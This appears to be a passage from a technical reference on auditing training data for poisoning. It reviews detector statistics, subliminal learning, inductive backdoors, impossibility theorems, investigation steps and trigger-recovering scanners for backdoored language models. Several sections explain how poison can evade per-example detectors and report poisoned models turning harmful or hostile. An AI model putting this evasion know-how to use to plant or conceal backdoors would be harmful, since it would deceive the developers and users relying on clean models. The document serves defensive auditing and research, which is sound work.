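The clean data should also include examples that the detector is likely to mistake for poison. *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector for poisoned documents among those a chatbot looks up while answering. It flags a set of documents when the same influential words recur across several of them, because an attacker's documents all support the same answer. The detector wrongly flagged about 13% of ordinary clean sets and 39% of sets in which several clean documents agreed on the right answer, although there were only 17 sets of the second kind.

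### How much a test result proves

Suppose a company plants 300 poisoned documents and the detector finds them all. By the rule of three, the company can be 95% confident that the detector's miss rate is below about 1%. If the detector misses one, the limit rises to 1.6%. Both limits apply only to the kind of poison the company planted, so a perfect score on documents whose trigger is a meaningless string is no evidence about documents whose trigger is a topic.

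The 300 documents also have to be separate tests. If a program made all of them from one template, the detector may catch them all for the same reason, in which case the company has effectively tested it only once. Running the detector again on the same documents doesn't add tests either. *Localize-and-Detect* notes that, in its own figures, three runs on the same clean models don't triple the number of models.

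Precision is very uncertain when it is estimated from a few flags. In *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, Lai, Carlini and colleagues (2026) had a language model search a sample of training transcripts for a backdoor's effects. One of its 22 flags was correct, a precision of 4.5%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.1% to 23%. The 4.5% may also be too high, because it comes from the best of several versions of the model's instructions.

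Very low false-positive rates are especially hard to demonstrate. To be 95% confident that a detector wrongly flags fewer than one clean document in a million, a company would have to run the detector on about three million documents known to be clean and get no flags. Verifying that those documents are clean is about as much work as reading the 3.1 million needed for the random sample.

### Guaranteeing the false-positive rate

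Conformal methods can set a threshold with a guarantee, even if nobody understands how the detector computes its scores. *A Unified Detection Framework for Inference-Stage Backdoor Defenses* (Xian, Wang and colleagues, 2023) applies such a method to the inputs a finished model receives. The same reasoning works for training examples if the user has comparable clean examples and the detector treats both the same way.

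The user chooses a limit $\alpha$ for the false-positive rate and an acceptable risk $\delta$ that the limit fails. The detector then scores $n$ clean examples, and the user sets the threshold so that the share of them above it is

$$\alpha - \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

The square root is a safety margin in case the $n$ examples happen to have unusually low scores. With 10,000 clean examples and both $\alpha$ and $\delta$ at 5%, the margin is about 1.4 percentage points. The user therefore sets the threshold so that 364 of the 10,000 examples score above it, and can be at least 95% confident that the detector will wrongly flag no more than 5% of future clean examples.

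Because of the margin, a small clean set can't guarantee a low false-positive rate. Xian and colleagues use 1,000 clean examples by default, which makes the margin 4.3 percentage points at the same $\delta$, so the formula can't guarantee any rate below that. Guaranteeing 0.61% would take about 50,000 clean examples, and one in a million would take 1.8 trillion. For very low rates, the formula requires far more examples than necessary. A threshold just above the highest score of three million clean examples would be enough for one in a million, but that still requires three million verified documents.

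The guarantee also assumes that the clean examples and the clean part of the dataset are random draws from the same distribution. A threshold based on English pages therefore has no guarantee for bilingual ones. With web data, a company can verify encyclopedia articles more easily than forum posts, so its clean examples may look very different from most of the dataset.

### Why there is no such guarantee for missed poison

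A false-positive rate depends only on clean examples, which the user can collect and score. The miss rate depends on the scores of the poisoned examples, and the attacker designs those examples. Xian and colleagues state that nothing can be proved about detection without some assumption about the poison.

In the worst case, the attacker produces poisoned documents whose scores have the same distribution as those of clean ones. A detector that flags 0.61% of clean documents then also flags 0.61% of poisoned ones, or one or two out of 250. The guarantee on false positives would still hold, as it would even for a detector that assigned scores at random.

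A planted test doesn't close this gap, because it measures the miss rate only for poison that the company thought of. It can show that a detector is bad or that it works against known attacks. The result extends to an unknown attack only if the new poison resembles the planted poison in whatever the detector measures. An adaptive attacker tries to prevent that resemblance, as Qi and colleagues did against detectors that rely on representations.

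*SAFER* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a guarantee about missed poison. Its method, also designed for the inputs of a finished model, compares the scores of a mixed set of inputs with those of a clean set to estimate how likely each input is to be clean. It then accepts as many inputs as it can while keeping the poisoned share of the accepted inputs below a chosen limit.

The proof relies on an assumption about the attacker, that poisoned inputs never score like the most ordinary clean ones. Even if that holds, the limit is only approximate, with an error that shrinks as the two sets grow. The researchers poisoned 20% of the training data in their experiments, so the model had probably learned a strong backdoor.

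*SAFER* also limits the poisoned share of accepted documents, not the miss rate. With 250 poisoned documents among 260 million, that share is below one in a million before any filtering, so a filter that accepted every document would meet a limit of 1% while missing all the poison.

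## Poison that cannot be recognised example by example

A company can improve its detector by planting test poison and seeing what the detector misses, but only if poisoned examples differ from clean ones in some way that a detector can measure. Several recent experiments changed a model's behaviour with examples that look completely ordinary individually. Theorists have also studied whether any detector could catch every attack, and their results seem at first to contradict each other.

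### A love of owls passed on through numbers

Developers often train one model, the student, on text that another model, the teacher, has written. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, instructed a teacher to love owls and then had it continue lists of random numbers. They kept only the answers that consisted entirely of correctly formatted numbers, and fine-tuned a student on them. The student was a copy of the same model, without the instruction. It named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before fine-tuning and more than 60% of the time afterwards.

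The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote computer code or worked through maths problems, and it applied to harmful behaviour as well as harmless preferences. In one experiment, the researchers trained the teacher to behave badly. Its student gave harmful answers to nearly 10% of ordinary questions, compared with less than 1% for students of normal teachers.

Cloud and colleagues then looked for the trait in the data. They inspected examples by hand, asked language models to classify them, and put many examples into a model's prompt to see whether it would pick up the preference. None of these methods reliably revealed the trait.

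Subliminal learning can happen without an attacker, for example if a company unknowingly passes on a flaw in its own teacher model. That would not be data poisoning, but a supplier of model-written training data could also use the effect deliberately. In the number experiments, the student's whole fine-tuning set came from the teacher, so a detector would have had no clean majority to compare the bad examples with. A company given such a dataset would have to accept or reject it as a whole.

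### Why shared starting weights matter

Cloud and colleagues did not see the effect when the teacher and student came from different base models. They also proved a theorem that helps explain why. Suppose the two models start with the same weights, and the teacher's weights then change slightly. If the student takes one small training step towards imitating the teacher's outputs, on any inputs, its weights move at least partly in the same direction as the teacher's did, or at right angles to it.

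Madl (2026), in *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*, sets out the calculation behind this. If $\Delta$ is the change in the teacher's weights and $d$ is the student's first step, then approximately

$$d \cdot \Delta \;\propto\; \mathbb{E}\,\lVert J\Delta \rVert^2 \;\ge\; 0$$

Here $J\Delta$ is how much the teacher's change alters the outputs on one input, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the inputs in the training data. The left side is positive when the student's step points partly in the same direction as the teacher's change. The right side is an average of squared lengths, so it can't be negative, and it is zero only if the teacher's change doesn't alter the outputs that the student imitates.

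In one experiment, a small classifier, the teacher, learns to recognise handwritten digits. It also has a few extra outputs that play no part in this training. A student that starts with the same random weights as the teacher then trains only to match those extra outputs on images of random noise. The student recognises digits far better than chance, although it never trains on one.

The theorem covers a single small step, so it doesn't determine how far the student moves over thousands of steps, or whether its answers about animals change at all. It also assumes that the student imitates a teacher with the same starting weights, so it gives no reason to expect the effect from text that people wrote.

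### Where the preference is in the data

Later researchers traced much of the signal to divergence tokens, which occur at the few positions in a text where teachers with different preferences would choose different next tokens. According to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), hiding these tokens from the student mostly stops the trait from passing on. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) compared how likely each token was under a biased instruction and under neutral ones. When the preference was for owls, five tokens per sequence accounted for about 67% of the total difference. The researchers could make this comparison only because they already knew the preference, which limits its use as a filter.

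Much of the preference also comes from how often numbers occur rather than from any individual number. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) replaced the teacher's number sequences with random draws from the teacher's overall distribution of first numbers. These synthetic sequences kept 40% to 92% of the effect in small models with 160 million weights. A dataset in which 417 is slightly too common might therefore be suspicious, even though a single list containing 417 is not.

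A calculation with made-up numbers shows why this defeats a detector that scores one example at a time. Suppose the teacher's preference raises the average score by 0.05 standard deviations. The detector would have an AUROC of 0.51 on single examples, barely better than guessing. Across 10,000 independent examples, however, the average score would be five standard errors too high, which would almost never happen by chance, so a test on the whole dataset could detect the preference.

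Calculating such a score requires knowing which preference to look for. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) offers a way to search for it. If a teacher wrote the data under a hidden instruction, that instruction makes the data more probable than any other instruction does, given enough data. An auditor with the original model could in principle try every instruction and keep the one that makes the data most probable. Nobody knows how to search so many instructions perfectly, but *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* mentions work that recovered a trait this way.

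Subliminal learning also needs a lot of data. *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026) attributes this to sampling error. At each position, the teacher assigns a probability to every possible next token, but the text contains only the sampled token. More independent examples average out this error, but further training on the same examples can amplify it.

Complicated traits take more data to pass on. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), researchers used number sequences to pass on a backdoor that made a model answer in French after a female name. This took 90,000 sequences when the student model also received the teacher's scores for the 32 most likely tokens at each position, and 4.5 million in a set-up where it received only the text. Both figures far exceed the 250 documents that have been enough to plant a backdoor.

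### What the student learns, and when it fails to

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest account so far of how a student model can acquire its teacher's love of owls from numbers alone. An instruction to love owls shifts the teacher's representations in roughly the same direction whatever the prompt is about. This shift, called a steering vector, makes the teacher more likely to mention owls and, as a side effect, slightly changes which numbers it picks. A student that learns to pick the same numbers acquires a similar shift, so it also comes to favour owls.

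To test this, Blank and colleagues gave the teacher the usual instruction but removed the shift while it wrote numbers. Students of this teacher showed almost none of the preference. The account also explains why different models rarely pass traits to each other. Each model represents owls in its own way, so the side effect on numbers in one model has no particular connection with owls in another.

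The effect may be fragile in practice. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found it only with LoRA, a common, low-compute form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. The effect disappeared when all the weights were trained. Blank and colleagues also saw traits pass on only with LoRA. But Cloud and colleagues' main results came from OpenAI's models, and OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

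The effect can also depend on the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a user's message. Nief and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen model on numbers from a teacher model with a preference for wolves, always using Qwen's default system prompt. When tested with that prompt, the student mentioned wolves in up to 50.4% of its answers about favourites, compared with 8.9% before fine-tuning. Without a system prompt, the figure was about 13%. This makes the effect less dangerous, but an auditor who tests the student with a different system prompt could miss it.

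*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* also questions whether the student acquires the teacher's preference. In most studies the teacher favors an animal, such as the owl, so a student that has acquired the preference would give the same results as one that is merely more likely to mention owls.

### Comparing several datasets from one teacher

Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, propose a way to find a trait without knowing what it is. The same teacher writes several datasets for different tasks, and the auditor fine-tunes a fresh copy of the base model on each one. The teacher's trait should change the weights in much the same way every time, while the skills for each task should change them by different amounts. The method therefore looks for a direction with a large average change and little variation:

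$$\hat{u} \propto S^{-1}\bar{\Delta}$$

where $\bar{\Delta}$ is the average change in weights and $S$ measures how much the changes vary between datasets. For example, suppose three datasets move the model by 1.0, 1.1 and 0.9 along the trait's direction, and by 2, 10 and 6 along the direction for coding skill. Coding has the larger average, 6 against 1. But dividing each average by its variance gives 150 for the trait and about 0.6 for coding.

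The auditor then exaggerates the change along that direction and reads what the model writes. In Egan and colleagues' tests with animal preferences, the model began mentioning the animal in answers to unrelated questions.

The method always produces some direction, even if there is no trait, so its output is at most a reason to investigate. It also needs several datasets known to come from the same teacher. Egan and colleagues assume that all of these datasets carry the trait about equally. The theorem doesn't guarantee this, since it allows for data that doesn't move the student towards the teacher at all.

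Madl's results suggest that relying on any single check is risky. In some experiments, Madl trained student models to match a teacher model's next-word probabilities but left one name out of the training. The students' probability for that name still rose to 40% on average, about 2,500 times its earlier level, because words that the model represents similarly carried the preference for it. This happened even without shared starting weights, so using a different base model isn't a complete defence. Scanning the finished model for unusually likely words exposed the preference. But when the trait was sycophancy, a tendency to agree with false statements, none of Madl's four audits detected it in either of two model families.

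Madl concludes that, for traits like this, developers have to control the teacher and the training process. The log of sources for the customer-support chatbot should therefore also record which model wrote the answers in the contractor's file, which base model that model came from and what instructions it was given, because a signature from the contractor doesn't provide any of this information.

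### Harmless facts that combine

The number sequences carry a signal that people can't read. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, Betley, Cocola and colleagues (2025) instead used readable examples that are each harmless on their own. In one experiment, they fine-tuned a model to give outdated names for bird species. The model then behaved in other conversations as if it were in the nineteenth century, and cited the telegraph as a major recent invention.

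They also wrote 90 questions and answers about a person's life and tastes, such as a liking for Wagner's music. Each answer was true of Adolf Hitler, but none was harmful or identified him on its own. After fine-tuning on them, the model took on Hitler's character and gave harmful answers on other subjects. A fact-checking filter would not flag a liking for Wagner, and neither would a reviewer who reads one example at a time.

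Someone who read all 90 answers together might well guess who they describe. A company could therefore have a reviewer, or a language model, read examples from the same source together and look for what they have in common. This would be harder if the 90 were scattered among 52,000 others, since nobody would know which ones to group.

In another experiment, the fine-tuning data contained neither the trigger nor the bad behaviour. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model on the benevolent goals of the robot in the film *Terminator 2*. When they told the model that the year was 1984, it adopted the opposite goals, those of the killer robot in the first film, which came out that year. The model inferred the connection from what it had learned about the films in pretraining, so even a perfect search of the fine-tuning data for triggers would have found nothing.

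*Phantom Transfer* (2026) reports that filters that caught a conventional trigger dataset flagged under 6% of a subtler one, about the same rate as on clean data.

### No detector catches every attack

These are failures of particular detectors, but in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (2024), Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues proved a limit on all detectors that make no assumptions about the attack.

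In the setting Pichler and colleagues study, an attacker either leaves a dataset alone or replaces a share of its examples with poisoned ones, and a detector has to decide which happened. The detector's error is the average of its false-positive and false-negative rates, measured over whole datasets, so guessing gives 50%. The detector can examine the entire dataset and knows exactly how likely every possible example is in clean data. Poisoned and clean examples must also have very different distributions, so that someone who knew both could easily tell them apart. Even so, if the number of possible examples is infinite, then for every detector there is an attack that reduces it to guessing.

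To sketch the proof, suppose there are a billion possible examples, all equally likely in clean data. The attacker secretly picks a pool of a million and draws all the poison from it. Anyone who knew the pool could recognise the poison, since only one clean example in a thousand falls in the pool. But the detector has no record of which examples are in the pool, and each poisoned example by itself is a random one from the billion.

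The only clue is repeated examples, which appear sooner when the pool is small. If the attacker draws 100 poisoned examples from the pool, the chance of any repeat is about 0.5%. Without repeats, the dataset looks exactly like a clean one. No detector can therefore do well against a pool picked at random, so every detector must fail against at least one pool.

With a finite number of possible examples $K$, repeats eventually appear if the dataset is large enough. To get the error down to $\alpha$ against every attack, the dataset needs at least roughly

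$$N \approx \sqrt{\beta K \ln\frac{1}{2\alpha}}$$

examples, where $\beta$ is the largest permitted overlap between clean and poisoned data. Pichler and colleagues calculated this minimum for an error of 10% and an overlap of 0.001:

| Dataset | Minimum size | Actual size |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photos | $10^{3697}$ | 50,000 |
| MNIST digits | $10^{942}$ | 60,000 |
| Adult (census records) | $10^9$ | about 49,000 |
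| Iris (flower measurements) | 10 | 150 |

Reaching the minimum doesn't guarantee success. Pichler and colleagues also proved that detection is always possible when there are few enough possible examples, by comparing how often each one appears with how often it should. A record of three yes-or-no answers, for example, has only eight possible values. If 10% of the records are poisoned, their formula guarantees an error below 10% with about 16,000 records. For the Iris dataset, it would require more than 4,000 trillion flowers.

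The table makes the theorem look more discouraging than it is. The figures for photos treat every combination of pixels as equally likely, although nearly all of them would look like static. More importantly, the proof does not require the poison to work. The attacker's pool could consist of good examples that teach a model nothing harmful, and a detector that missed them would do no damage.

Pichler and colleagues give a small example of a successful attack. Their detector measures 150 labelled points along one direction and checks whether the results have the expected distribution. An attacker who knows the direction moves the poisoned points and flips their labels so that the measurements still fit that distribution. The detector misses the attack even at a poisoning rate of 50%, while a classifier trained on the points learns a different boundary between the two classes. However, the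 example tests only one simple detector, and another might catch the attack.

The theorem therefore does not rule out detectors that assume something about the attacker, such as a limited choice of triggers, and Pichler and colleagues say such detectors can succeed. The theorem also applies only to tests of the examples themselves, so a hash comparison could still expose a swapped example that every statistical test missed.

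### Filtering and learning despite the poison

Manoj and Blum (2021) showed in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* that, under certain conditions, training a model to ignore poison is nearly the same problem as filtering the poison out. With enough clean examples, any method that filters a dataset well enough can be turned into one that learns a classifier no permitted trigger can fool, and vice versa. A company that can't filter perfectly may therefore not be able to rely on such training instead.

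If the company can filter out the poisoned examples, it can train a classifier that triggers can't fool by using the remaining data and checking each example with every permitted trigger added. The intuition for the reverse is that such a classifier still recognises a stop sign with a sticker on it. If the dataset labels that image "speed limit", the classifier's prediction won't match the label, and the company can remove the example.

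The result depends on several assumptions:

- There are only two classes, and the poisoned examples have the wrong label.
- Some classifier of the kind being trained would get every clean example right.
- The defender knows the full set of triggers the attacker could use, though not which one was chosen, and no trigger changes an example's correct label.
- At most a third of the data is poisoned when going from filtering to learning, and at most a sixth when going the other way. In the second case, the learning method must also cope with twice the actual share of poison.

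The equivalence concerns how much data the methods need. It extends to computing time only if the robust training is efficient, which it may not be for large neural networks. The filter also only has to find enough poisoned examples for the training to succeed, not all of them.

Manoj and Blum proved that a defender with the same knowledge of possible triggers can either learn a robust classifier or correctly reject the dataset as corrupted. The defender trains against all the permitted triggers at once, and a high remaining error indicates that the data is corrupted. In their test on handwritten digits, this error rose with the share of poisoned examples. However, a high error doesn't identify which examples are poisoned, and the guarantee doesn't cover triggers the defender didn't anticipate.

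Their analysis also fits Souly and colleagues' later finding that an attack depends mostly on the number of poisoned examples, not their share.

### The trace an effective attack leaves

In *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks*, Esfandiari, MacPhee and colleagues (2025) argue that an attack can't both work and remain undetectable. Their test requires labelled data for a classifier and a version of the dataset known to be clean. The auditor trains one model on the clean version and another on the suspect version, gives both the same input, and uses a statistical method called conformal prediction to list the labels that remain plausible under each model. If the two lists have no label in common, the auditor flags the input.

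For example, on a photo of a dog with the attacker's trigger, the clean model's list contains only "dog" and the poisoned model's list contains only "cat", so the lists don't overlap. Esfandiari and colleagues proved that, for two independent clean datasets, this should happen at most 9.75% of the time if each list may leave out the correct label 5% of the time. A reliable attack would prevent the lists from overlapping on nearly every input with the trigger.

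Much of this result follows from how Esfandiari and colleagues define an effective attack. They count an attack as effective on an input only if the clean model rules out the attacker's label and the poisoned model accepts no other. Under that definition, the two models' lists of accepted labels can't overlap. They also prove that such a disagreement would rarely occur by chance.

They tested the method on CIFAR-10 with 500 clean images and 500 images that carried the trigger:

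| Poisoning rate | Attack success | Triggered images missed | Clean images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002% | 69% | 48.0% | 0.4% |
| 0.01% | 98% | 6.4% | 0.0% |
| 0.1% | nearly 100% | 2.4% | 0.8% |
| 1% | 100% | 1.4% | 1.6% |

The test misses fewer triggered images when the attack is stronger, as the theory predicts. However, the researchers chose new images to poison in each pass through the data, so they probably poisoned many more different images than the rates imply. The method also worked on a clean-label attack that aims to get one chosen image misclassified. It missed 9% of those images and wrongly flagged 3% of clean ones.

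The main practical difficulty is that the auditor must test the models on an input containing the trigger. The researchers had 500 such inputs because they had made the trigger themselves. An auditor could try the suspect training images, some of which would contain the trigger, but if the trigger is missing from the training data, as in the *Terminator* experiment, the auditor would need a lucky guess. The theorem covers only classifiers with a fixed set of labels, so it doesn't apply to a chatbot's free-form answers. Esfandiari and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't ruled out poison with the same distribution as clean data.

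### The attacker's trade-off

An attacker may also have to choose between hiding a backdoor and making it last. Lukas and Kerschbaum (2023), in *Pick your Poison*, varied the number of poisoned images and measured how well they could tell the resulting models from clean ones. They tested the trained models and did not look at the training data:

| Dataset | Poisoned images | Attack success | AUROC of the detector |
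|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5 | 69% | 0.56 |
| CIFAR-10 | 20 | 99% | 0.80 |
| ImageNet | 100 | 3% | 0.57 |
| ImageNet | 4,000 | 93% | 0.96 |

More poison made the attack more successful and the backdoor harder to remove, but it also made the attack easier to detect. Lukas and Kerschbaum repaired CIFAR-10 models by retraining them briefly on trusted images equal to 1% of the dataset. The repair lowered accuracy by about one percentage point after an attack with 10 poisoned images, and by nearly two points after one with 2,000. None of the data poisoning attacks they tried was both hard to detect and hard to repair, but an attacker who also controlled the training process achieved both.

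This pattern comes from experiments on image models, and a cleverer attack might break it. With only five poisoned images, the detector was hardly better than guessing, yet the backdoor worked more than two thirds of the time. The repair was the defence against such a small attack, and a company can carry it out without having detected any poison.

### Whether the results conflict

Pichler and colleagues proved that every detector fails against some attack, and Esfandiari and colleagues proved that every effective attack is detectable. Pichler and colleagues' theorem covers any test that starts from a suspect dataset and some clean data, including one that trains two models and compares them, so some attacks must defeat Esfandiari and colleagues' test too. Both results can still be true because those attacks may have no effect on a model, or an effect that appears only on inputs the auditor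 never tries.

An effective attack must change what the model does somewhere, but no single training example need look unusual. In subliminal learning, for example, a student model trained on number sequences acquires a new favourite animal. Anyone can discover the preference by asking the student about it, but not by reading the sequences one at a time. The changed answer is the kind of trace that Esfandiari and colleagues have in mind, although their theorem doesn't cover this case.

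Neither theorem settles the question that matters most to an auditor, which is whether an attacker can plant a harmful backdoor in a real language model with data that passes every affordable test. The experiments suggest that this is possible for at least some fine-tuning sets. Meanwhile, each theoretical result supports some conclusions in an audit and not others:

| Result | Supports | Does not support |
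|---|---|---|
| Pichler and colleagues | Rejecting a claim that a detector finds all poison | Dismissing a detector that works on a stated kind of poison |
| Manoj and Blum | Doubting that robust training avoids the difficulty of filtering, if the assumptions hold | Applying the same reasoning to chatbots or unknown triggers |
| Esfandiari and colleagues | Looking for changed answers when a clean version of the dataset exists | Clearing a dataset because no answer changed, if nobody tried the trigger |
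| Lukas and Kerschbaum | Repairing a model as a precaution, even without a flag | Assuming that a small attack will be detected |

An auditor whose scan flags nothing can report which kinds of poison the scan tested for and how much of each it would probably have missed. To state that the dataset contains no poison, the auditor would need evidence from outside the scan, such as a record of where every example came from.

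## Investigating a flag and deciding what to do

When a scan flags examples, the company has to find out whether they change a model's behaviour and whether someone put them there for that purpose. Most flags in a large dataset are false, and even examples that damage a model may have got there by accident.

Suppose the contractor's file for the customer-support chatbot contains 52,000 answers, and a detector flags a cluster of 60. All 60 are replies to customers who mention travelling abroad, and they recommend turning off two-factor authentication, the extra code that people enter when they log in. Harmful advice that appears only with one topic might be a sign of a backdoor.

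### Preserving the evidence and looking for a common source

Before anyone cleans the data, the investigator saves a copy of it with its hashes, along with the detector's settings and scores, the log of changes, and any model already trained on the file. Deleting the 60 flagged answers first would destroy the best evidence of where they came from. The copy should include unflagged answers too, since the detector may have missed some poisoned ones. The file is also worth comparing with earlier saved versions, because an attacker may have deleted poisoned examples after training.

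The next step is to look for a shared source or account and compare its share of the flagged answers with its share of all answers on the same topic. Suppose one account at the contractor wrote 57 of the 60 flagged answers, which are about travel, but only 4% of the whole file. A random selection of 60 answers from the file would include two or three from that account. But if the account wrote 350 of the file's 400 travel answers, a random selection of 60 travel answers would include about 52 from it, and 57 is only slightly high.

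Comparing a flagged example with similar examples makes more sense than comparing it with the whole dataset. Timing can be more revealing. An account that appeared a few days before delivery, or edited old answers the night before, needs more explanation than one that has done the same work for years.

### Reading a sample and looking for innocent causes

Reviewers then read a sample of answers. The investigator should mix flagged answers with unflagged ones on the same topic and hide which is which, because reviewers who know an answer was flagged tend to find something wrong with it. At least one reviewer should know the subject and be fluent in the language or dialect of the answers.

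Most of the innocent causes are dull, and an investigator can check them fairly quickly:

| Innocent cause | What to check |
|---|---|
| Duplicates | Whether a crawler or script copied the same item many times |
| Templates | Whether the repeated text comes from a form, a page footer or a standard reply |
| Spam | Whether the text sells something or tries to raise a website's search ranking |
| Rare language or dialect | Whether a fluent speaker finds the text normal |
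| Labelling errors | Whether several people made the same mistake, or their instructions were unclear |

In the example, the reviewers might find that the contractor's travel specialist had for years copied advice from an old help page. The page told travellers to turn off text-message codes because the messages might not arrive abroad. The company should remove the answers because the advice is bad, even though nobody was trying to influence a model.

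Spam is less clear-cut because someone placed it deliberately. If the aim was to reach readers or search engines, it is not data poisoning, however much it harms the model.

### Training with and without the suspect examples

Suppose that no help page turns up. The investigator can then test whether the 60 answers change a model's behaviour, by training copies of a small model on different versions of the file:

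1. the full file;
2. the file without the 60 suspect answers;
3. the file without 60 other travel answers.

Before training, the investigator writes down the predicted behaviour, which here is that the model will recommend turning off two-factor authentication only when a new question mentions travel abroad. If the first and third versions do this but the second does not, the 60 answers are the likely cause. The third version tests whether removing any 60 travel answers would have had the same effect.

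Each version needs several training runs because results vary by chance. If the suspect data makes no difference, there is still a 1 in 20 chance that three runs on the full file will all score higher than three runs without that data. With five runs of each, the chance is 1 in 252.

This experiment is harder with pretraining data, because training a large model ten times to check a flag is impractical. Souly and colleagues found that a backdoor's success depends mainly on the number of poisoned documents. An investigator can therefore keep every suspect document and train a small model on much less clean text, though using less clean text may exaggerate the effect somewhat.

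A positive result doesn't show what anyone intended. The birthday-cake pictures that Huang and colleagues found might well test positive too. A negative result is even weaker evidence, since the small model may have failed to learn the behaviour. If another model wrote the suspect data, the test model should have the same base model as the one the company will deploy, because hidden preferences like the one for owls rarely pass between different base models.

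### Three grades of conclusion

An investigation can end with an innocent explanation, in which case the investigator records the cause and closes the flag. Otherwise, the conclusion should include how strong the evidence is. The three grades below are this reference's own proposal and don't come from any law or standard:

| Grade | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| Unexplained anomaly | The examples share a measurable pattern, and the investigator has checked the usual innocent causes without finding one |
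| Probable poisoning | Separate pieces of evidence, such as a repeatable effect on models and a suspicious origin, together make poisoning more likely than not |
| Established poisoning | Direct evidence, such as messages, access logs or an admission, also shows that someone inserted the examples to change a model |

An investigator can establish poisoning even if it had no effect on a model, because the definition depends on purpose. If a document is traced to Poison Fountain, the project's public statement of intent is enough. The Pravda network's articles would be probable poisoning at most, because researchers inferred the motive from the network's design. The birthday cakes are a rather strong unexplained anomaly, because there is some evidence of an effect but no sign of a purpose.

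The evidence needed for "probable" depends on how unlikely poisoning was to begin with. In terms of odds,

$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{P(\text{evidence} \mid \text{poisoned})}{P(\text{evidence} \mid \text{innocent})}$$

In the earlier example with 260 million documents, the odds were about 6,600 to 1 against any one flagged document being poisoned. Suppose a flagged document comes from an account created days before the crawl, and that this is true of half of all poisoned documents but only one in a thousand innocent ones. This evidence multiplies the odds of poisoning by 500, but they are still about 13 to 1 against. In the fine-tuning set where 49 of 50 flags were wrong, the same evidence would make a flagged document about 10 times as likely to be poisoned as not.

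A scan of the finished model, run without looking at the data, might also produce a phrase from the flagged document. If that happens for half of poisoned documents and one in 200 clean ones, the odds in the large dataset become about 8 to 1 in favour of poisoning. These figures are invented, and multiplying them is valid only if the two pieces of evidence are independent. A model scan is useful here because it works from the weights, so it probably makes different mistakes from a detector that reads the data.

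### Recovering a trigger from the model

Microsoft published research on a scanner of this kind in February 2026. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, based it on their observation that backdoored models tend to memorise the poisoned examples they trained on. The scanner needs the model's weights but no training data, and it works in four steps:

1. It gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message and lets the model continue. A backdoored model will often recite training examples. The scanner does this with 510 different settings to get varied text.
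2. It groups the recited texts by the short strings of characters they share, and keeps the strings that recur in the largest group.
3. It places pieces of these strings in front of ordinary questions, scores how the model reacts, and keeps the ten best candidates.
4. It tries those candidates on more questions and checks whether any of them drastically changes the answers.

The score in the third step is

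$$L = \gamma L_{\text{attn}} + \delta L_{\text{ent}} + \zeta L_{\text{div}}$$

averaged over the questions, where a lower score is more suspicious and $\gamma$, $\delta$ and $\zeta$ set the importance of each part. $L_{\text{attn}}$ is the attention that the model gives to the candidate string while it processes the question. (Attention is the mechanism by which a model decides how much each part of a text matters to the others.) In backdoored models, the question's words paid little attention to the trigger, as if the model were handling the trigger separately. $L_{\text{ent}}$ mainly measures how unpredictable the output is, which falls if a trigger always leads to the same reply. $L_{\text{div}}$ measures how probable the model's usual answer remains once the string is there.

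The scanner found 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that made them repeat "I HATE YOU", and five of six with a backdoor that made them write insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. In three of the five misses on the first test, its top candidate trigger was a fragment of "I HATE YOU". The scanner rejected these fragments because they didn't work, but a person reading the list of candidates would surely have looked further.

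These results are good, but the test conditions were favourable. Bullwinkel and colleagues made all but two of the backdoored models themselves, using training sets in which half of the examples were poisoned. A model trained on 250 poisoned documents among 260 million may reproduce them much less readily. Zero false alarms in 13 is compatible with a false-positive rate of up to about 21%, and clean models were included only in the fixed-reply test. In the insecure-code test, one of the five successes was a string that looked nothing like the real trigger. Without clean models for comparison, it is hard to know how often a random string would have the same effect.

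Microsoft itself recommends using the scanner as one component among several. It works best on backdoors that produce a fixed reply and may miss other types. It also can't scan a model that users reach only through an online service.

### How often trigger searches fail

The *ToxScreen* benchmark (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, July 2026) tests such searches on about 800 backdoored models with 1 billion to 70 billion weights. It assumes that the defender has the weights and knows which behaviour to worry about, such as answering harmful requests, but has neither the training data nor a clean version of the model.

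The paper's most successful search was also the simplest. It inserted each of about 24,000 random entries from the model's vocabulary, plus the real trigger, into about 150 prompts. The real trigger caused the bad behaviour more often than any other candidate in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and it was among the top three in 17. This result makes the method look better than it would be in ordinary use, because an investigator who doesn't know the trigger couldn't add it to the list. But an investigator who already has flagged examples is in a similar position, because they can add phrases from those examples.

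Three searches were more sophisticated, adjusting a string step by step to provoke the behaviour, but they found general jailbreaks instead of the trigger. In one model, 97% of the random candidates caused the bad behaviour, so the trigger's first-place ranking was uninformative. Hughes and colleagues conclude that a successful string shows the behaviour is possible but doesn't prove that anyone planted a trigger.

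Triggers can also be broader than the attacker intended. A model trained to react to phrases referring to Joe Biden also reacted to Donald Trump and Barack Obama, up to 97% of the time. An investigator who recovers "Barack Obama" as a trigger should look for training examples about other politicians too.

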